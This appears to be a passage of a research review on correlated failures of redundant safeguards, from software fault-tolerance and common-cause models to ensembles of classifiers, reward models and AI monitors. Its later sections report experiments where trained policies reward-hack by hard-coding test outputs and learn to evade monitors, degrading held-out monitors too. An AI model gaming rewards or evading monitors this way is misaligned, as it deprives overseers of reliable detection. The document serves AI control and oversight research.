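When developers test programs by comparing their outputs, they can't distinguish identical wrong answers from correct ones. Each round of fixes therefore leaves those shared failures in place, and after exhaustive testing they are the only failures that remain.

In Popov and Littlewood's best case, the programs never produce the same wrong output, and comparing their outputs works as well as running both on a shared set of tests with known answers. When two monitors can only flag or pass an action, two misses are always the same output, so the monitors are in the worst case, in which comparison doesn't improve the pair.

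Faults that overlap only in part are easier to find. In an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), Susan Brilliant and John Knight considered a fault A in one program and a fault B in the other. They defined the overlap ratio *r* as the proportion of A's failures on which B produces the same wrong output. A test that triggers B alone leads the developers to fix B, after which B can no longer hide A. If no test ever triggers B alone, developers have to wait for a failure of A outside the overlap. On average this takes

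1 / (1 − *r*)

times as many random tests as they would need with known answers. The factor is 2 when half of A's failures overlap, 10 at 90% and 50 at 98%. At 100%, comparison never finds the fault.

Brilliant and Knight concluded that testing by comparison is almost as good as testing against known answers unless *r* is very close to 1. Faults with identical failure behavior were very rare in the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, though partial overlaps were much more common. In one project on reactor protection software, comparison found 18 errors after all other checks were complete, about 14% of all the errors detected.

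### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who work with hardware have long planned for common-cause failures. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The simplest way to include such events in a calculation is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a proportion β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every component at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each of two components fails with probability *q*, both fail with probability of about

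β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives. Adding a third component of the same kind lowers the total only to about 0.0010, because the common causes disable that component too. Dividing every component's failure probability by ten reduces the joint failure probability by a factor of about eleven, whereas independence would give a factor of 100.

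The common-cause term also limits how much a second component can help. However reliable the components are, the pair fails at least β times as often as one component alone, so with β = 0.1 a second component cuts failures by at most a factor of ten. Bishop derived the same formula for programs and compared it with data from thousands of programming-contest entries. As the programs became more reliable, the benefit of pairing them rose to about a hundredfold and then leveled off, which corresponds to a β of about 0.01. For the two language-model judges in Yang's tests, the formula gives a β of about 0.46, so a second judge could at best roughly halve the misses.

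A single β can't be negative, so it can't describe layers that cover each other's weaknesses and therefore fail together less often than independent layers would. It also represents dependence as a fixed property of the components, regardless of the inputs they receive.

### How engineers estimate β and separate components

Nuclear engineers start by deciding which components might fail together. A report by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a common-cause group as a set of components that have a high potential to fail together, usually because they are similar in ways such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Analysts use operating experience to estimate how often such groups fail, and update the estimates periodically. Most US nuclear risk assessments use more detailed versions of the beta-factor model, which give separate probabilities for two, three or more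 components failing at once.

Individual plants in other industries rarely have enough failures to count, so assessors often score the design instead. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* lists Humphreys' method and two international standards, including IEC 61508 on electronic safety systems, as ways to set a β for a particular plant. According to Interoperable Europe's summary of *IEC 61508-6:2010*, an annex gives a method for hardware-related common causes. Assessors answer a checklist about the design, with questions such as whether cables run separately, whether the designers worked without contact with one another, and whether different people test and maintain each channel. More protection against common causes gives a lower β.

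Engineers use the term "coupling factor" for a feature that exposes several components to the same cause of failure. If damp makes two sensors in the same room fail, the damp is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors include shared designs, hardware, installation and maintenance. Engineers can often remove a coupling factor without knowing which root cause will occur, for example by buying from a second manufacturer or putting the sensors in different rooms. For AI monitors, coupling factors would include a shared base model, shared training data and labels from the same people.

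### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The lessons about separate teams, shared tests and comparison carry over to AI safeguards, but radar echoes don't change in response to a program's mistakes, and debugging changes only the program. Training a policy against a monitor changes the actions the monitor has to evaluate, while the monitor stays the same.

Suppose something steered the inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment until they all came from the 2,297 on which one program, version 3, had failed. The table shows how two possible backups from the other university would perform.

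| Backup program | Failure rate on all inputs | Failure rate where version 3 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 0.09% | 14% |
| Version 22 | 0.97% | 2.3% |

If a system fails only when both of its programs fail, version 22 is a better backup for version 3 than version 20 is, even on random inputs. In the million tests, version 22 failed together with version 3 on 52 inputs, while version 20 did so on 325, about six times as many. An engineer who compared only overall failure rates would choose version 20, because it fails a tenth as often as version 22 on ordinary inputs. If someone steered the inputs to those on which version 3 fails, the pair with version 20 would fail on 14% of them, compared with 0.03% of random inputs.

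Cybersecurity is a closer precedent in this respect, because attackers also look for weaknesses and change their methods. Ee and colleagues draw their frameworks for AI mainly from that field, and one of them catalogs attackers' tactics. But a policy in training can receive a monitor's verdict on every attempt, while an outside attacker may learn little from a blocked one.

Adaptation also undermines back-to-back testing. Brilliant and Knight's result depends on random tests that sometimes trigger one fault without the other. When two programs run on random inputs, a long period without disagreements is evidence that few unshared faults remain. But if a developer penalizes every action that either of two monitors flags, the policy may stop producing the harmful actions on which the monitors disagree. The remaining harmful actions would be those that both miss, which is equivalent to an overlap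 ratio of 1. Disagreements could therefore disappear without either monitor having improved.

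## Experiments on ensembles of classifiers and reward models under optimization

Knight and Leveson tested their programs on random inputs, but training against a monitor pushes a policy toward the cases the monitor gets wrong. Machine learning researchers have studied this kind of pressure in two simpler settings. In one, they alter images until a group of classifiers mislabels them. In the other, they optimize a language model's answers to score well with a group of reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. Researchers call such a group an ensemble when they combine its outputs into a single verdict.

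### Why an image that fools one network often fools another

An adversarial example is an input changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. These examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others. This happens even when the networks have different architectures and were trained on separate samples of data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict the right label but that small changes to the pixels can disrupt. The patterns belong to the data, so separately trained networks tend to learn similar ones, and a change that corrupts such a pattern can mislead every network that relies on it. In the terms of the Eckhardt–Lee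 model, the altered image is hard for all of them.

Another explanation, reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is geometric. Two networks that learn the same task have similar boundaries between classes. In one study, the gap between two networks' boundaries was smaller on average than the distance from an image to either boundary, so a change that moved an image across one would often move it across the other. The explanations are compatible, since networks that use the same patterns are likely to have similar boundaries.

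*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between models trained with different learning objectives, such as a network trained to label images and one trained by comparing images with each other. If the same is true of monitors, training them on different objectives may reduce the correlation between their failures more than giving them different architectures would.

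### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to reduce the overlap by training the networks together. Each network assigns a probability to every label, and the ensemble averages these probabilities. The method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains the networks to distribute probability differently among the wrong labels, while still letting them all favor the correct one. A change to the input that raises one network's probability for a wrong label, such as "cat", should then be less likely to raise it in the others.

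For an image with correct label *y*, ADP minimizes

L = Σₖ CEₖ − α H(F) − β log D.

The cross-entropy CEₖ is the negative logarithm of the probability that network *k* gives to *y*, so it is small when the network is right and confident. F is the ensemble's average prediction. Its entropy, H(F) = −Σⱼ Fⱼ log Fⱼ, is large when the ensemble spreads probability over many labels. D measures diversity. To calculate it, take each network's probabilities for the wrong labels, scale them to form a vector of length 1, and use these vectors as the columns of a matrix M. Then

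D = det(MᵀM).

For two networks, D = 1 − *c*², where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If both networks spread probability over the wrong labels in the same proportions, *c* is 1 and D is 0. If they put that probability on entirely different wrong labels, *c* is 0 and D is 1. The constants α and β, which Pang and colleagues set to 2 and 0.5, weight the last two terms.

With ten labels and three networks, the ideal solution gives each network a different three of the nine wrong labels. For a photo of a dog, one network might give 10% each to car, frog and ship, while another gives 10% each to plane, truck and cat. The entropy term is needed because without it the best solution is for every network to put 100% on the correct label, leaving no probability to spread over different wrong labels.

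Pang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of color photographs in ten classes. Under a common attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, an ordinary ensemble classified 23.4% of the altered images correctly and the ADP ensemble 48.4%. Most of this gain did not depend on the diversity term, since accuracy was 43.2% with β = 0. On unaltered images, ADP made the individual networks slightly worse but lowered the ensemble's error rate from 6.8% to 6.6%.

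Other methods target the weaknesses more directly by using each network's gradient, which shows how its error would change if each pixel changed slightly. GAL, from the same year as ADP, penalizes networks whose gradients point in similar directions, because the same small change to an image would then increase all their errors. *TRS* (2021) encourages diverse gradients and also requires each network's output to change smoothly, because a gradient describes only what happens very close to the original image.

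In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead trained each network on correctly labeled images that carried the other networks' misleading features. A network could do well by relying on different features from the others, even fragile ones. In a DVERGE ensemble of three, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. The figure was 60–70% for ADP and over 80% between two of the three GAL networks. These conditional miss rates show that ADP's networks shared most of their weaknesses, even though training had made them assign different probabilities to the wrong classes.

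### What stronger tests left of the gains

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested ADP and two other ensemble defenses with attacks suited to each. The table gives their accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images.

| Ensemble | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% | 0% |
| Networks that each learn a different grouping of the labels | 57% | Under 5% |
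| Networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

For the first two, the retest allowed changes of the same size as the original test. For the third, it allowed changes less than a third as large, which should have been easier to withstand. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the original attacks on ADP had stopped before reaching full strength, so the reported accuracy mostly reflected the weakness of the test.

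Later ensembles followed a similar pattern. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) retested an ensemble whose members learned from differently transformed images and found that it provided some protection, but that adding more members did not increase it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a standard set of attacks succeeded 52% of the time against a more recent ensemble, while an attack tailored to that ensemble succeeded more than 85% of the time.

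DVERGE's low transfer rates did not make the whole ensemble secure either. Yang and colleagues call its robustness "quite low" against an attacker with full access to the ensemble, and explain that the method spreads weaknesses instead of removing them. In tests by *TRS*'s developers, large changes transferred from other models left DVERGE with 20.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with over 85% for TRS. ADP's history is a reason to treat developers' results for their own methods with caution.

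An ensemble can be easy to fool even when attacks on one of its networks rarely transfer to another, because attacking the whole ensemble involves a different search. A transfer test finds a change that fools one network and checks whether it also fools another, much as a held-out monitor is tested after training against a different one. An attack on the ensemble looks for a change that fools enough networks at once, which is closer to training a policy against every monitor.

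Suppose 10% of the possible changes to an image fool any given network. If three networks fail independently, 0.1% of the changes fool all three. Someone who tries changes at random and can check the result has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 1,000 tries, and a 99% chance within 5,000. If the networks had identical weaknesses, ten tries would give a 65% chance. Independence makes the search about a hundred times longer, which helps if each try takes much time or money, or if a failed try alerts someone. It does not stop someone who can keep trying, and a search guided by the networks' scores can be much faster than a random one.

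### Reward models that differ only in their last stage of training

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The usual model assumes that people prefer answer 2 to answer 1 with probability

σ(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₂ − *r*₁)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward model's scores. The developers then optimize a policy's answers for high scores. At first the answers improve, but after a while the scores can keep rising as the real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is a form of reward hacking.

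Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimized answers with best-of-*n* sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so the policy does not change. The reinforcement learning usually included a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced people in labeling the training data and measuring real quality.

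Each ensemble had five smaller reward models built from the same pretrained language model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and fine-tuning is the shorter stage that adapts it to a task. The five members were also fine-tuned on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the part that outputs the score. Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows how these rules would score two poor answers that each deserve a 1.

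| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two cautious rules protect against an error by one member, but no rule helps when every member makes the same error.

With best-of-*n*, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. Eliminating it with a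 single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

During this training, the variance between ensemble members roughly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with flipped ones when the policy optimized the mean, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors of individual members. When disagreement was penalized, the variance rose by only about 20% with flipped labels. Gold scores were also higher, so the penalty had prevented some real exploitation. Without the gold scores, the small rise in variance could have meant that the policy had moved to errors the members shared, as can happen when developers correct two programs only where they disagree.

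However, the design made shared errors less likely than they would be in practice. The gold model defined which answers were good, and the flipped labels were random, so the training data could not contain a systematic human bias for all five members to learn.

### Shared pretraining and shared errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and also varied pretraining. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On a Reddit summarization task, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

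Optimization revealed differences between the models that the ordinary test had not shown. When two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not. Picking the best of 64 raised the average score by 2.21 points on the model that made the choice. The gain was 89% as large when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by models with different pretraining. Some of the gain was real improvement, which any good model should score higher. But both groups scored the same summaries, so the gap between 89% and 76% suggests errors that came from shared pretraining.

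The researchers compared single reward models with ensembles whose five members differed only in fine-tuning, and with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. The table gives results for ensembles that used the mean score. A win means that a larger evaluator model rated the optimized answer above one from the original policy. The last row covers the smallest reward models. It shows how the evaluator's average score for summaries changed when the researchers cut the penalty for moving away from the original policy to a third of its earlier value.

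| Test | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning only | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64: wins | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32: wins | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a weaker penalty: change in score | −1.33 | −0.85 | −0.47 |

Separate pretraining helped in every row, but further optimization still lowered quality in the last row. On dialogue, differences in fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain, and a second evaluator found no significant difference between ensembles with separately pretrained members and ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

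Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that policies had picked up from the reward models despite the ensemble. They found five:

- Dialogue answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
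- Those summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

Some of these habits exaggerate slight preferences in the data. For instance, people preferred somewhat longer summaries, but training produced summaries far longer than they preferred. The researchers suggest that ensembles can indicate uncertainty about cases close to their training data, but that on cases far from that data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training the policy moves it toward those unfamiliar cases.

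The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the evaluator. The larger evaluator in the table was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, although its scores were not used to train the policy. Under reinforcement learning, it detected less reward hacking than the second evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on this data. Keeping an evaluator out of policy training was therefore not enough to make its errors independent of the reward models' errors.

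### Later ensembles and the limits of disagreement

Several follow-ups tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers, and it performed about as well as three full models. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from averaging out noise in the final stage of training, which is possible even when the members share almost everything else. More separation may still help, since *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of added weights resisted reward hacking better than members with only separate output layers.

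*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested much more varied judges, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral model families. The policy's reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when judging a solution to a math problem. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. The panel was not fully independent of the policy, because one of the four judges was the model being trained. The other three were frozen models from other families, but they did not prevent the decline.

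Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how much averaging can achieve. If *J* judges have errors with equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

*v* = σ² (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

The panel is then worth *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one test with real models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If their errors had equal variance, this corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

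Searching through more answers offsets part of this advantage. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the panel overstates the quality of the best-scoring of *K* answers by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, apart from any constant offset. This bound is the same for 181 answers scored by the four judges as for 32 answers scored by one, because 32 to the power of 1.5 is about 181. The bound assumes that the judges' errors keep the same distribution during the search, so it does not cover reinforcement learning that changes the distribution, as happened in the experiments with reward models.

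As in back-to-back testing, comparing the judges with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. If five judges all give an answer a 6, their agreement doesn't show whether it deserves a 6 or a 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a matching result for training. As an ensemble grows, its independent errors cancel, but the policy approaches the optimum for whatever bias the members share.

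Finding shared errors therefore requires an outside measure of quality, but Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in this measure looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. Their figure of 1.5 relied on another learned judge as the measure, so noise could have made the panel look more correlated than it was. If that judge had the same biases as the panel, using it would instead have hidden some of the panel's shared errors.

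In a further test on math problems with known answers, Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 solutions to each problem. A panel of five judges picked a correct solution about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and its scores overstated quality less. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not reliably pick better solutions than the plain mean. The small model rarely solved a problem, so the judges had few correct solutions to pick.

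### Disagreement before and after optimization

Both lines of research test whether disagreement measured before optimization still protects an ensemble afterwards, and the results depend on what the models disagree about. ADP trained networks to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes on ordinary images, but this did little to make their weaknesses differ. DVERGE measured the weaknesses directly, and its networks rarely failed together when an attack was optimized against only one of them. They gave much less protection against an attack optimized against all of them.

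Reward models disagreed more under optimization, but the ensembles still had errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models ranked summaries less similarly as reinforcement learning progressed, especially if they had different pretraining. The same kind of training produced the long summaries and the lists, so the rise in disagreement alone could have misled a developer into thinking that the ensemble was becoming more diverse and therefore safer.

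The gains lasted better for reward models than for image classifiers, partly because the tests were less severe. An image counts as misclassified if the attacker finds one allowed change that works, whereas the reward experiments averaged over a policy's typical answers and often kept the policy close to where it started. The reward results are probably the better guide to a short training run with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The image results suggest the gains may not last under a long or intensive search.

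Neither setting closely resembles a stack of monitors around an AI agent. The members of these ensembles all receive the same image or answer, whereas a stack may combine a chain-of-thought monitor, an action monitor and an activation probe, which have different inputs. This might make their failures less correlated, but training can also change the reasoning and the activations. The ensembles also evaluated single images or answers instead of long series of actions, and the experiments did not measure joint miss rates on harmful acts at a fixed false alarm rate.

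Most of these experiments also optimized against the whole ensemble, so they provide little evidence about a monitor held out while the policy trains against another. DVERGE's transfer tests and the held-out evaluators come closest, but they concern mislabeled images and poor answers rather than misbehavior by an agent. An agent penalized for misbehaving can start doing the task properly, an option that an attacker altering an image doesn't have.

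## Experiments that train a model against one monitor while others watch

Researchers can test whether a penalized agent starts behaving honestly by putting one monitor's scores into its reward and recording several other monitors' scores on the same answers. Earlier experiments found that a model penalized for visible misconduct can keep misbehaving while showing fewer signs of it. The Aether experiments, which Joey Yudelson wrote up, tested whether such training also weakens monitors that were not used in it.

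### One trained monitor and five held-out ones

The policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its task was a set of short programming problems called MBPP-Honeypot. Only one public test determined whether an answer passed, so the policy could hard-code the expected result instead of solving the problem. Its reward was essentially

R = R_task − λP.

R_task was 1 if the code passed the test and 0 otherwise. P was the trained monitor's suspicion score, from 0 to 1, and λ set the size of the penalty. A separate small penalty for length also slightly favored hard-coding, because hard-coded answers are short.

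In runs where the policy stayed honest, its task score leveled off at about 0.6. If the monitor gave honest answers a suspicion score of 0, hard-coding received a higher reward whenever its suspicion score was below 0.4 with λ = 1, or below 0.8 with λ = 0.5. Yudelson used both values of λ, and in some runs raised it steadily from 0 to 1.

Four of the six monitors were language models. Two used Haiku 3 and two used Deepseek-chat, and in each pair one monitor read only the policy's output while the other also read its chain of thought. Haiku 3, the weak model, had an AUROC of 0.9 on example answers (a d′ of about 1.8), and Deepseek-chat, the strong one, had 0.99 (a d′ of about 3.3). The other two monitors were activation probes. One was a general deception probe, and the other was trained on human-written honest and hard-coded solutions to these problems.

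The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The same text therefore always produced the same activations, so any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in the text. This makes the results easier to interpret but excludes the shift in activations that Wong and colleagues measured in their own policy.

A control run used the same training without a penalty, because a policy that learns to hard-code changes the mix of answers its monitors receive even if no monitor affects its reward. In the control, most monitors became slightly worse at separating hard-coded from honest answers, and the study subtracted this decline from the declines in the other runs.

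The main comparisons included only runs in which the hard-coding rate exceeded 10% at some point. Monitors have nothing to detect without hard-coded answers, but this filter also removes the runs in which the penalty worked best. The comparisons therefore show what happens to held-out monitors when a policy learns to misbehave, but they don't measure how often policies do so.

### Which monitors lost accuracy

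Training against a probe strongly degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against a weak language model degraded the probes, but after training against a strong one, most of the other monitors seemed to become better at distinguishing hard-coded answers from honest ones.

Feedback spillover therefore occurred between monitors that work in very different ways. This may be partly because all six depended on the policy's text, since even the probes read activations that the frozen model computed from it. Yudelson could not have predicted whether training against language models would help or harm the probes, or whether training against the probes would help or harm the language models. In some cases the monitor used in the reward lost less separation than the held-out ones, and the study does not explain why.

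The strong language model was very hard to evade, and a policy trained against it began hard-coding answers only when the penalty was very low. When the policy evaded one version of the weak monitor, its hard-coded answers usually got lower suspicion scores from the other version too. Training against language models also slightly lowered the probes' suspicion scores. Training against probes sometimes lowered the language models' scores, but this seemed less common and the estimates were very uncertain.

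### When honest answers start to look suspicious

A held-out monitor can degrade even if it still gives misbehavior a high score. In one run, the policy trained against the weak language model monitor that read both its reasoning and its output. By the end, the monitors had failed in three ways.

| Monitors | Suspicion of hard-coded answers | Suspicion of honest answers | Separation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
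| Weak language models | Fell to about zero | About the same | None |
| Strong language models | Stayed high | Rose | Reduced |
| Probes | High | Rose to the same level | None |

The d′ of the strong monitor that read both reasoning and output fell from 3.75 to 1.25, corresponding to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The policy probably came to present its correct code much like its hard-coded answers, so the monitor began to rate both as suspicious.

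Under the normal-curve model from the first section, a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms before training would have missed about 2% of hard-coded answers. If the scores of honest answers then rose by 2.5 standard deviations and nothing else changed, the same threshold would still miss about 2% of hard-coded answers but flag about 80% of honest ones. Resetting the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% would raise the miss rate to about 65%.

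A lab that tracked only misses would have found nothing wrong in this run unless someone checked the flagged answers and saw that many were honest. If the lab trusted the alarms, it would have concluded that the policy hard-coded almost everything.

This was a single run, chosen to illustrate the effect, so it does not indicate how common such failures are. But it shows that training a policy against a weak monitor can make a much stronger monitor less effective, even when the policy never trained against the stronger one.

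### How far a held-out monitor falls with the trained one

Average changes reveal little about what happens when a policy evades a strong monitor, because that rarely happened. The study therefore also measured how closely the monitors moved together. For all the runs that trained against monitor A, take the fall in A's average suspicion of hard-coded answers and the fall in held-out monitor B's. The slope β of the line that best fits these pairs estimates how far B falls for each unit that A falls:

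β = expected change in B's fall / change in A's fall.

If A's suspicion score drops from 0.90 to 0.80 while B's drops from 0.80 to 0.789, B's score has fallen 0.11 times as far. A slope of 1 means B's score tends to fall as far as A's, and a negative slope means B's score tends to rise as A's falls. The calculations included runs with little hard-coding because even small changes help to estimate a slope.

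When training lowered a strong monitor's suspicion scores, the weak monitors' scores fell by about as much or more, with slopes of about 1 or higher. The slopes for the other monitors were much smaller when training lowered a weak monitor's scores. Training against probes may have slightly lowered the weak monitors' scores, but the 90% interval for the change included zero.

The steep slopes are consistent with the finding that strong monitors were good to train against, because a held-out monitor's fall is the slope multiplied by the fall in the monitor used for training. For example, if a strong monitor falls by 0.05 and the slope is 1, a held-out monitor also falls by 0.05. If a weak monitor falls by 0.8 and the slope is only 0.3, the held-out monitor falls by 0.24, almost five times as much.

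When a strong monitor's score fell in the experiments, it often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9. The slopes are therefore little evidence about a policy that evades a strong monitor completely. They also don't establish that evading one monitor causes the other's score to fall, since a large change in the policy for some other reason could move both scores.

The same calculation using d′ instead of average suspicion generally gave weaker links. If that result is correct, held-out monitors are more likely to suffer evasion than degradation, and a lab could recover much of their value by resetting their thresholds after training. Yudelson was unsure how seriously to take the result. Neither slope measures how often two monitors miss the same answers.

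All of these results come from a few dozen training runs of one starting model in one environment. Many combinations of monitor and penalty have only a handful of runs, so their intervals are wide. The evidence that spillover can occur is stronger than the evidence that it occurs between any particular pair of monitors. The most plausible specific patterns are that a policy able to evade a strong language model will also evade a weak one, and that training against one language model affects other language models more than it affects probes. But the second pattern fits poorly with how badly the language models did after training against a probe.

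### Held-out judges from other developers

Wong and colleagues came closest to a replication. They took a policy trained against one language-model judge and scored its answers with three other judges. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, was smaller and wrote no chain of thought, so every judge read only its output. The table shows how much accuracy the judges lost over the first three runs.

| Judge | Role | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
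|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | In the reward | −43% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | −30% | −48% to −12% |

The held-out judges lost 70% to 79% as much accuracy as the judge used in the reward. They came from three other developers, so buying a second judge from another developer would have given a lab little protection here. However, all four judges used the same prompt, which is what engineers call a coupling factor. Wong and colleagues suggest that the result could have come from using judges that weren't strong enough or from how the judges were prompted.

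Three runs is a small sample, although none of the intervals includes zero. The figures give accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they combine evasion with degradation. They also don't subtract a control, and some of the loss might have occurred without any penalty, as it did in the Aether study. Despite these limits, both experiments suggest that a language-model monitor can lose much of its accuracy when a policy trains against a different one.

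### Strong and weak monitors as training signals

The Aether study suggests that training against a strong monitor may harm a lab's held-out monitors less than training against a weak one. Joshua Clymer, whose project proposal helped inspire the study, offered a possible reason. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps, and a few steps can make a monitor only slightly less effective. If the monitor is strong enough, the first steps toward misbehavior lower the reward, so training reverses them before the policy reaches a form of misbehavior that would escape detection. With a weak monitor, the policy can reach more such forms in a few steps. Clymer presented this explanation as plausible but unproven. It also requires a large enough penalty, because training will reinforce the first steps if misbehavior raises the reward even when the monitor detects it.

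Testing accuracy before training may not identify the stronger monitor. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, the four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy when used in training. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 properly solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

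Outside programming, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in policies trained with judges that did not reason. A separate judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, detected it. To limit the reward hacking, the researchers penalized one policy for moving away from its starting point. They tried four penalty sizes, the largest a hundred times the smallest, and none measurably improved the results under the separate judge. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a small penalty of this kind stopped overoptimization when combined with a cautious ensemble. The contrast suggests that such a penalty may not make up for a poor training signal.

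The separate judge remained useful because it detected what the training judge rewarded. In the Aether case study, by contrast, a strong held-out monitor lost much of its accuracy after the model was trained against a weak one. A lab that holds out its best monitor can't assume that the monitor's strength will keep it accurate.

Wong and colleagues found that when the monitor's average penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward early in training, the policy tended to hack the reward less (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores also tended to fall more as the policy's activations changed (−0.24). Under the heaviest penalties proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving only wrong answers.

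When penalties were light and infrequent, the policy learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor. Such a policy misbehaves more often, but its misbehavior may be easier to detect.

### Probes that survived training

Three experiments with probes found less damage than the Aether study. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond politely to toxic online comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment. Either a text classifier or one or more probes picked the least and most toxic replies, and the training made the model favor the least toxic over the most toxic. The researchers kept two other probes, trained on separate data, out of this process, and fitted new probes to the model after training.

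| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training against the classifier reduced toxicity most but left the held-out probes least accurate, even though the classifier didn't use the model's activations. Training against a probe reduced other probes' accuracy less. Wehner and Fritz suggest that this training encouraged the model to preserve the features that the probes use, because it had to distinguish between replies that the probes scored differently.

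A simpler explanation may be labeling errors, since the same text classifier supplied the labels for judging the probes. If the model trained against the classifier learned to exploit its errors, some of those labels would be wrong, and an accurate probe would appear to fail. The experiment also used only one run of each kind, and the results were noisy. In a second method, which added a probe's score directly to the training loss, the probe signal brought no advantage: the held-out probes ended with an AUROC of about 0.945, compared with 0.957 after ordinary training.

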